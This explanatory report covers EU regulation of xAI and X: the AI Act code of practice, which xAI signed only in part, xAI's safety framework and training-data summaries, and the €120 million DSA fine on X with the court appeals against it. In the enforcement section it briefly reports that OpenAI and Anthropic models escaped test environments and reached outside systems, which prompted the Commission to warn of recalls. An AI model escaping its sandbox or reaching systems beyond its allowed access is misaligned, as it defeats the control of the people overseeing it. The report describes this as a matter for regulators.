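# Elon Musk, xAI and European regulators: the AI Act code of practice and the Digital Services Act

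## Which European laws apply to X and Grok?

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2025 it signed one of the three chapters of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI models. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined Musk's social network X €120 million for breaking EU rules on online platforms.

The code of practice belongs to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The fine came under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) describes the fine as the first penalty under the EU's rules on online content. xAI's choice about the code had no bearing on the fine, which concerned how X runs its platform. People easily confuse the two matters because the Commission enforces both laws and Grok is a feature of X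 as well as a separate product.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA covers every digital service that connects consumers to goods, services or content, but its strictest duties apply to a short list of companies. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population. A platform above that threshold becomes a "very large online platform" once the Commission designates it.

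The European Commission made its first designations on 25 April 2023. Its press release, *Digital Services Act* (2023), lists two search engines and 17 platforms, including Twitter, which Musk renamed X that July. The Commission used user figures that companies had to publish by 17 February 2023, and the designated companies then had four months to comply. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, counts nearly half of the designated companies as non-American, including TikTok, AliExpress and Zalando, which is more than the public argument might suggest.

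The broadest duty comes from Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which requires the provider of a very large platform to identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service, and from the service's "related systems". The provider must do this every year, and also before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors, and harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so the provider must also assess its platform's effect on lawful speech.

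Article 35 then requires the provider to reduce the risks, such as by changing its interface, recommendation system or terms. An independent auditor checks the work. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) interprets this as letting the provider choose which risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision.

The fine on X rests on three narrower duties, and Data Phoenix's *The European Commission finalized its preliminary findings on X* gives their article numbers. Article 25 forbids deceptive design, meaning interfaces that mislead users or manipulate their choices. Article 39 requires platforms to keep a public record of the advertisements they have shown, and Article 40(12) requires them to let researchers use data that is already public on the platform.

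A case usually begins with a request for information from the Commission, which can separately penalise inaccurate or incomplete answers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA*. If the replies do not satisfy the Commission, it can open formal proceedings. By November 2024 it had done so against five platforms, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), and only the X case had reached the next stage, preliminary findings.

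Preliminary findings are a provisional statement that the platform has broken the law. According to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*, the company can then examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and change its practices, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, where it sits with the national regulators. If the Commission still finds a breach, it can adopt a non-compliance decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover and an order to change the practice. The Commission can add periodic payments to force compliance. The company can challenge the decision at the General Court, the EU court in Luxembourg that hears such cases first. X has done so, and one dispute there is over who counts as the provider of X.

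### The AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, and for the models they run on. xAI's signature of the code of practice concerns the models. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, and a company outside the EU, such as xAI, must appoint a representative inside it.

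Article 53 applies to every provider of such a model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
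- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of a smaller class of models, those with systemic risk. These providers must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail), and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

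A model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model in the class on its own initiative. xAI seems to expect its models to be in the class, since the chapter it signed, on safety and security, covers the Article 55 duties.

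The code of practice is one way to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A company can decline a chapter without breaking the law, but a provider that stays outside the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in its recitals (the explanatory preamble) that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. A company that signs a chapter can therefore still be in breach of the law.

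The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but Grok models released since August 2025 do not get this grace period.

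### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both laws require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk", but they use the term differently. The DSA does not define it. Article 34 instead gives an open-ended list of systemic risks, which academic critics quoted in PPC Land's *Systemic risk* regard as a weakness. Under the DSA, the size of the platform's audience makes a risk systemic. The AI Act defines the term as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

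Palumbo argues that the difference may be very small in practice. The AI Act's list of harms looks closed, but it includes "society as a whole", which is broad enough to cover nearly anything. The DSA speaks of risks "in the Union" and the AI Act of effects "on the Union market", but both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so the two phrases may mean much the same. This argument is persuasive about the harms but less so about who has to act and why. Palumbo grants that a model can create systemic risk with few customers, a significant difference from the DSA. X would be a very large online platform even if it had never offered any AI, while a new Grok model could fall into the AI Act's top class on the day of its release, before anyone on X had tried it.

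### Who owns X and Grok

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and founded xAI as a separate company the following year. In March 2025 xAI acquired X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion (Fortune, 2026), which put the social network and the chatbot Grok under one parent. Musk said at the time that the two companies' futures were "intertwined".

On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, had acquired xAI. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that xAI's investors would receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. When the Commission fined X, it belonged to xAI, and both have since become part of SpaceX.

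Ownership affects the maximum fine under both laws, because each sets it as a share of the turnover of whichever company or companies count as the provider. Under the AI Act, ownership also affects who supervises. The July 2026 amendments, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises, give the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same group of companies. Grok is such a system, and national authorities would otherwise have had a larger role in supervising it.

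### Why Grok can fall under both laws

Grok is the name of a family of models, a standalone app and a feature inside X. The models are the simplest case. They fall under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, and xAI is responsible for them as their provider.

The app is an AI system, so other parts of the AI Act apply to it. Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and synthetic images, audio, video and text must carry a machine-readable mark. Since the start of December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the ban covers tools made for this purpose, as well as any system from which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider lacks adequate safeguards.

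Whether the DSA applies to the Grok app in its own right depends largely on its audience. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT under the DSA at the end of August 2026, so a chatbot can reach the strictest tier without being part of a social network. Grok was not designated that day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in the last quarter of 2025, without a breakdown by region. Grok would pass the threshold of 45 million EU users only if more than half of them were in the EU.

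Grok needs no designation of its own as a feature of X, because X already has one. Vergnolle argues that X's yearly risk assessment must include Grok, since Grok is either part of X's service or one of its "related systems". That reading fits the wording of Article 34 well. It also fits the Commission's earlier requests for information, described by the European Audiovisual Observatory, in which the Commission asked large platforms how they had assessed the risks of generative AI. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. The Commission extended its investigation of X to Grok in January 2026 but has not yet ruled on whether X's risk assessment must include it.

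The AI Act also applies to the embedded Grok, and the legislators tried to limit duplication with the DSA. A recital in the original act, which Palumbo discusses, covers models built into very large platforms. A provider that meets the DSA's risk duties is presumed to meet the matching duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. In the 2026 recitals, the European Parliament and Council call the DSA assessment the "first point of entry" for examining an embedded AI system, but leave the AI Office free to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. If X's reports leave Grok out, that examination has no DSA assessment to start from, and it is hard to see how xAI could claim the presumption.

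The two procedures also stay separate inside the Commission. Officials may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. When they set a fine, they should take account of any final penalty the same provider has received for the same conduct. If Grok produced an illegal image and a user posted it on X, the DSA case would depend on whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading. The AI Act case would depend on whether Grok had adequate safeguards against making them.

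## What did xAI sign in July 2025, and what did it decline?

On 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, xAI announced on X that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. It did not sign the other two chapters, which cover transparency and copyright. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes the company as calling other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, and xAI as the only company that signed a single chapter.

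### What xAI accepted

The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its requirements are far more demanding than those in the rest of the code. Each provider must write a Safety and Security Framework, a document explaining how it will assess and reduce the risks of its models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary that xAI's own framework links to, gives the deadlines. The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies as one with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

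Every signatory must assess four risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company starts by writing scenarios of how each harm could occur. It then tests the model, for example with adversarial attacks or with trials that measure how much the model helps a person do something dangerous. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond anything the company's models have yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities that emerge later. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict the model, add safeguards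 or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment.

The company sends the results to the AI Office in a model report before release. Afterwards it must monitor how people use the model and give independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards. It must report serious incidents within deadlines that depend on their severity, such as two days if critical infrastructure is affected. The public sees much less, since a signatory need only publish high-level summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where this helps to reduce risk.

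### What xAI declined

The transparency chapter centres on one form, in which a company records each model's architecture and size, intended uses, training method, data sources and volume, and the computing power and energy used. The company must keep the form up to date and store it for ten years. The AI Office can request it, and the company must give businesses that build on the model the parts they need within 14 days. The code encourages companies to publish the form but does not require it.

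The copyright chapter deals mainly with crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. EU law lets companies mine text and data they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. A signatory's crawlers must therefore obey machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not visit. They may not get around paywalls, and they must skip websites on an EU list of persistent copyright infringers. The signatory must also take technical measures to stop its models from producing infringing material, forbid infringing uses in its terms, and name a contact for complaints from rights holders.

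### The case for xAI's objection

xAI's statement did not identify the requirements it had in mind, but there is a reasonable case against the copyright chapter. Article 53 of the AI Act asks for a policy to comply with EU copyright law. The code turns this into specific duties, some of which concern what a model produces, even inside another company's product. A company that follows the chapter also gets no guarantee that it complies with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts. It takes on extra work, and a rights holder can still sue.

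Google and Meta had similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed the code despite objecting to requirements beyond existing copyright law, slow approvals and the possible disclosure of trade secrets. Meta refused the whole code because, Shah reports, it thought the text created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

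The objection to the transparency chapter is much weaker. Article 53 already requires most of the information in the chapter's form, and the company can keep the form out of public view. It is hard to see how this could be "profoundly detrimental to innovation" when the chapter xAI accepted involves far more work.

xAI must still comply with Article 53, even though it declined the two chapters. Signing them would have given it a ready-made way to prove compliance, and the European Commission expects it to use "alternative adequate means" instead.

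### What a signature is worth

The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The 2026 amendments rule out a presumption that a company following the code also complies with the Act, although the Center for AI Safety predicted in July 2025 that regulators would assume this. Signatories therefore get a more modest benefit, which is knowing in advance what evidence the AI Office will accept as a starting point.

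A company that declines has to design that evidence itself and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. Declining may not give it much more freedom. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies outside the code to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the AI Office will judge xAI's copyright policy against the chapter that xAI called an over-reach.

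### Musk's earlier support for safety law

xAI's choice is broadly consistent with what Musk had said about AI regulation. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

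SB 1047 and the code's safety chapter both concern a handful of large developers and the risk of very severe harm, and neither regulates copyright. Someone who supported SB 1047 could consistently sign the safety chapter and reject the others. A less generous explanation is that xAI needed a safety framework anyway, because California passed a law narrower than SB 1047 in 2025, while the copyright chapter would have constrained how xAI gathers training data. Both explanations could be true, and xAI's conduct since July 2025 is better evidence of its commitment than its motives at the time.

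### xAI's safety framework

Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. The company said that it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. It now states in *Trust & Safety* that it publishes a detailed model card for each frontier model. Under the code, xAI must also give the AI Office separate model reports, which the public cannot check.

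xAI has issued several versions of its framework. The August 2025 version (xAI, 2025) covered malicious use and loss of control and outlined quantitative thresholds. xAI wrote the December version (xAI, 2025) to comply with California's new law. The current version (xAI, 2026) cites the European code directly and took effect on 30 June 2026, a month before the Commission could enforce the Act. It adopts the code's four risks and follows the same sequence of scenarios, tests and decisions. In it, xAI commits to a full assessment at least once a year and to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable.

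The framework is weakest on how xAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. It refers to risk tiers, thresholds and safety margins, but defines no tier and gives no numbers. It also lacks the forecast the code requires of when Grok might reach a higher tier. The public text has become less specific on this point since August 2025. The AI Office may hold a fuller version, since the code allows companies to publish only a summary. Without published thresholds, nobody outside xAI and the AI Office can tell whether a particular Grok model met them.

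The main independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. xAI received an F overall and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its best grades were two Ds, for its safety framework and for sharing information. The assessment found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no tests of whether Grok could carry out AI research. It also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

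The June framework came too late for the experts to consider. It partly addresses the last criticism, since models must now pass the evaluations before public release, but it still does not list AI research among its main risks. The index depends heavily on public information, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor practice. But xAI chose how much to disclose, and five of its competitors answered the survey.

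### The training-data summary

Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it has signed the code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". The leading companies ignored this duty for most of the first year. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three companies for releasing models without meaningful summaries, though all three had signed the code.

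xAI published its first summary on 8 July 2026, six days before Grok 4.5 reached the EU market. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), from a company that had signed the whole code, was also public by late July. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company reports more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text and more than a billion images. It used all six kinds of source on the template, from public datasets to its users' conversations with Grok. These figures reveal little about scale. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, points out that a small open model with three billion parameters falls in the same top band for text.

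xAI's answers on copyright are the best public evidence of its "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Asked whether it had signed the code's commitments on opt-outs, xAI ticked "No". That answer is accurate for a company that declined only the copyright and transparency chapters, but Maynard takes it to mean that xAI had not signed the code at all. xAI wrote that it respects opt-out signals, but its only example was X users who had opted out of training, even though its model was trained on pages from across the web.

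The second version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), also covers Grok 4.6. It appeared on 12 August, after the company had changed its name and ten days after enforcement began. The company now states that it respects websites' instructions not to use their content for training. It also uses a US government list of piracy markets "as a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude. Both practices resemble the copyright provisions that xAI called an over-reach, but they are looser. The code specifies the opt-out protocol that crawlers must follow and requires the exclusion of listed sites.

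Under the template, a company should list the most relevant domains it crawled. xAI listed none in the first version of its summary and only X in the second. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had named specific sites. The lab graded the summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), and mostly gave them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It singled out xAI for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content, a conspicuous gap after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

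The table compares xAI with other companies, using safety grades from the Future of Life Institute and training-data findings from the AI Accountability Lab and Maynard.

| Company | Code chapters signed | Safety grade, July 2026 | Training-data summaries, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | C+ | Separate summaries for individual models |
| OpenAI | All | C | Published for some models, missing for GPT-5.6 Sol |
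| Google | All | C | One document for a whole model family |
| Microsoft | All | Not graded | Published, with some yes-or-no questions answered in prose |
| Mistral | All | F | Separate summaries, but no crawler name |
| xAI | Safety and security | F | Published for Grok 4.5, with X the only crawled site named |
| Meta | None | D+ | Published for Muse Spark |

Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to its wider safety practice. Mistral signed the full code but came last in the index, and Meta finished three places above xAI without signing any of it.

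### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where those dialogues fail. The office's capacity is also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models.

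The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* has the fullest account, from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions.

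No reliable public source confirms whether xAI received a request. Virkkunen named no companies and said the safety questions had not gone to every provider. Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the reported recipients of the safety requests. On copyright, xAI had published a summary in July, which makes a request less likely, but it could still have received one if it had not answered informal questions.

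The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped test environments and reached outside systems in July. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it had asked both companies for more details about their incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their own models, including their evaluation results. xAI's compliance with the chapter it signed depends largely on such declarations.

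## Why was X fined €120 million, and has the decision held?

The Commission fined X for three breaches of the DSA. X's paid checkmarks misled users, its advertising records were incomplete and hard to search, and it kept researchers from accessing public data. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, correctly describes these breaches as failures of transparency. Press reports often get this wrong. B.T.'s *USA's regering vil slutte sig til Musks sag mod EU-bøde til X* (2026), a Danish article based on Reuters, reports a breach of rules on online content, and Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) write of "content-moderation rules". In a separate case, the Commission is still examining how X handles illegal content.

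### From investigation to decision

The DSA's strictest duties began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. X's first risk assessment was due that day, but X delivered it in mid-September. The Commission sent its first request for information in October and opened formal proceedings on 18 December. Over the next six months it questioned X further, interviewed researchers and a former Twitter employee, and tested X's tools itself. It issued preliminary findings on all three breaches on 12 July 2024.

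X replied on 26 September 2024, after the Commission had twice extended the deadline. In February 2025 X asked for feedback on its arguments, and the Commission answered that it was still examining them. The Commission issued its decision on 5 December 2025. The public first saw the text at the end of January 2026, when the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The committee's copy of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) has many figures redacted, but it sets out the evidence and X's replies at length.

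### The paid checkmarks

From 2009, a blue checkmark on Twitter meant that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. On 9 November 2022, soon after Musk bought Twitter, the company began selling the checkmark to anyone for $7.99 a month. It paused sales two days later because buyers were impersonating Donald Trump, the drug company Eli Lilly and others. Sales resumed in December with new conditions, such as a confirmed phone number, but buyers still did not have to prove their identity. The badge looked almost the same as before, and clicking on it still displayed "This account is verified".

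X told the Commission that people reviewed every application. Assuming that the reviewers did nothing else for 40 to 60 hours a week, the Commission calculated that they spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account. That assumption favours X, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the underlying numbers are redacted in the committee's copy. The exact time matters less than the lack of an identity check, since a reviewer with ten minutes would still not have known who owned the account.

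In papers supporting its own 2023 risk assessment, X acknowledged that some users "may mistakenly interpret" the checkmark as proof of identity. The company had done no research into how users understood it. X explained the checkmark's new meaning on a help page, but users had to click three times from their timeline to get there.

X argued that press coverage had made the change common knowledge and that the DSA does not require a platform to verify anyone. The European Commission answered that X had more than 100 million users in the EU, while most of the coverage and announcements were in English. It also accepted that X could choose its own verification policy, as long as it did not present unverified accounts as verified.

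X's complaint that the Commission never tested whether the average European user was deceived is stronger. The main evidence on this point was a survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, in which more than half of respondents thought the checkmark still required proof of identity. The respondents were American, and the survey took place before the DSA applied to X. Germany's regulator had also told the Commission, after a brief early review, that X explained the checkmark transparently. The Commission considered the deception too obvious to need a statistical test. That is reasonable for a label reading "verified" on an account whose owner nobody has identified, but a European survey would have made the finding harder to challenge.

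### The advertising records

Article 39 is meant to help outsiders find scams, disinformation and other harmful advertising. X's search tool required the user to name one advertiser, one EU country and a period, so anyone looking for fraudulent advertisements already had to know who had placed them. The results came as a spreadsheet with links to the advertisements instead of their content, so the content was no longer available if the advertiser deleted the post.

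Every report took at least 200 seconds, even an empty one. The European Commission's technical staff found that the user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and that the report appeared only after exactly 100 checks. When the testers sent the 100 checks in quick succession, they got the same report within 15 seconds. X blamed technical constraints and denied slowing the tool on purpose, but it had earlier told the Commission that the wait was "based on the design" of the tool. The Commission concluded that the delay was deliberate. Its tests show convincingly that the delay was unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence of intent, since a fixed number of checks could also result from careless engineering.

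The records were also incomplete. A researcher at ISC-PIF, a Paris research institute, collected 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 French users between September 2023 and April 2024. Only 58% of a random sample of 250 appeared in X's records, and only 52% of a larger sample from some of the biggest advertisers did. The researcher attributed the gap largely to suspended and deleted accounts, but the law requires platforms to keep the records for a year after an advertisement last runs.

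X objected that the random sample was small and entirely French. But a random sample of 250 has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap, and the Commission found the same problem in Germany, where a report on one advertiser listed more than 260 advertisements in May 2024 and none in June. X also cited a study by the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst that had found its records accurate. That study checked ten advertisements one day after they appeared, so it could not have detected records that vanished later.

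Article 39 also requires access through an API, an interface that lets other software query the records directly. The Commission's tests of X's API all ended in an error message, even with a $100-a-month subscription. X blamed a bug that it said it had fixed on 13 July 2024, the day after the preliminary findings, but the API failed again when the Commission tried it in February 2025. X also pointed to its independent auditors, who had concluded that it complied with the duty to keep public advertising records, even though they had been unable to get the API to work.

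X has a better argument about what the law requires of the search tool. Article 39 calls for "multicriteria queries" but does not list the criteria, and X's tool had three. The Commission says users must be able to search by nearly every item the records must contain. It dropped one of its preliminary objections, accepting that this need not apply to promotional posts by users. The General Court may prefer X's narrower reading, but that would not excuse the missing advertisements or the broken API.

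### Access for researchers

Until spring 2023, Twitter let thousands of academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. X had closed that programme by the time the DSA applied to it. For the first ten weeks under the DSA, researchers could find only the commercial service, which charged $100 a month for 10,000 posts or $5,000 for a million. A survey of researchers found that more than a hundred projects had stopped between April and November 2023. X told the Commission that researchers could have requested free access through a general email address, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known about it.

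X introduced an application form on 9 November 2023 and received 151 applications in two months. It approved none before 26 January 2024, almost five months after the duty began. By 8 May it had given access to 12 researchers.

Three employees handled the applications alongside other work. They rejected at least two applicants for being based outside the EU, although Article 40(12) contains no such condition. They rejected others because their research did not appear to be "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission reads "solely" as limiting how researchers use the data, not what the whole project is about. This reading is more natural, since the article requires only that the research contribute to understanding those risks.

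Successful applicants received six months' access, regardless of how long their projects were due to last, and a tenth of the old monthly allowance. X's terms also prohibited scraping, the automated collection of public pages, without X's written agreement.

In its defence, X argued that it had balanced researchers' rights against its own legitimate interests without any guidance from the Commission, and that it had good reasons to resist indiscriminate scraping. The lack of guidance could explain some disputes over eligibility, but it hardly explains why X approved nobody for months. X does have an interest in stopping companies from copying its data in bulk, but it could let eligible researchers scrape while keeping the ban for everyone else.

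### How the Commission set the fine

According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission based the amount on the nature of the breaches, how seriously they affected users in the EU and how long they had lasted. Some accounts describe €120 million as 6% of X's revenue, which would require an annual turnover of exactly €2 billion. This appears to be a misreading of the DSA's 6% cap as a standard rate.

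X's revenue is also the wrong figure for working out the cap, since the Commission regards the provider as a larger group than X.

### Who is the provider of X?

The Commission addressed its decision to four parties: X Internet Unlimited Company, the subsidiary that runs X in the EU; X Holdings; X.AI Holdings, the parent company since xAI's merger with X in March 2025; and Musk. It holds them jointly and severally liable, so each can be made to pay the whole fine.

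The DSA does not define "provider", so the European Commission drew on the "single economic unit" doctrine from competition law. Under that doctrine, EU courts hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary's conduct if the parent has decisive influence over the subsidiary. They presume such influence when the parent owns all the shares, unless the parent can prove otherwise. X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which owned X Internet through a chain of other companies. As evidence of Musk's control, the Commission cited the company's statement that he "ultimately controls" X Holdings, along with his posts announcing the paid checkmarks and defending the end of free data access.

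The practical case for this approach is strong. A duty that binds only a subsidiary may change very little if the subsidiary carries out decisions made higher up. The DSA also bases fines on the turnover of an "undertaking", competition law's term for an economic unit.

X replied that the Commission had addressed its 2023 designation only to the EU subsidiary, and that EU decisions bind only those to whom they are addressed. It added that the DSA places its duties on a "provider", not an "undertaking". The Commission answered that it designates services rather than companies, and that "undertaking" is a term specific to competition law. The second answer is awkward for the Commission, which relies on competition cases for its own definition. The Digital Markets Act, a companion law on competition between large platforms, uses "undertaking", so the legislators could have used it in the DSA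 too. The court could reasonably decide either way.

In July 2024 the Commission had defined the provider more broadly, as Musk and every company he controlled, including SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink. X objected that these businesses were unrelated to the platform, and the final decision left them out. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so a future decision could include SpaceX under the same ownership test.

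### The court cases

The challenges reached the General Court on 16 February 2026. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases: a joint one by X Internet and X Holdings (T-113/26), one by X.AI Holdings (T-120/26) and one by Musk (T-121/26). *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) also reports three cases, while The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine* reports four. In a statement quoted by ADF International, a Christian legal advocacy group, X blamed the decision on an "incomplete and superficial" investigation.

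The court's summary of the X.AI Holdings case, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), lists eight pleas. In three, the company disputes its liability as a provider, on much the same grounds that X raised in 2024. In another three, it argues that the Commission read Articles 25, 39 and 40(12) too broadly. For example, it argues that Article 25 protects users' "free and informed decisions", not their general impression of a service.

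The two remaining pleas concern procedure and the fine, and both include points specific to X.AI Holdings that look difficult to answer. The company complains that the Commission never formally notified it of the objections before adopting the decision. The Commission had sent its preliminary findings to Musk, X Holdings and X's EU subsidiary eight months before X.AI Holdings became the parent company. X.AI Holdings also argues that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. It further objects that the Commission used the wrong parameters to set the fine, gave inadequate reasons and ignored the novelty of the alleged breaches.

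X.AI Holdings also claims that the Commission denied it full access to the evidence, which X had fought over throughout the investigation. The Commission let X's outside advisers read the full file for five days in a secure room in August 2024 and later gave the company 33 more documents, but it refused to hand over copies of the whole file. Brandstätter and Hirst expect the judges to examine these restrictions, which could affect other companies under investigation.

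X.AI Holdings wants the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, to annul it for X.AI Holdings alone or reduce the fine. If it won only on its own liability, the findings of three breaches would stand, and X Internet and X Holdings would still owe the fine. The pleas about the three articles are a greater threat to the decision.

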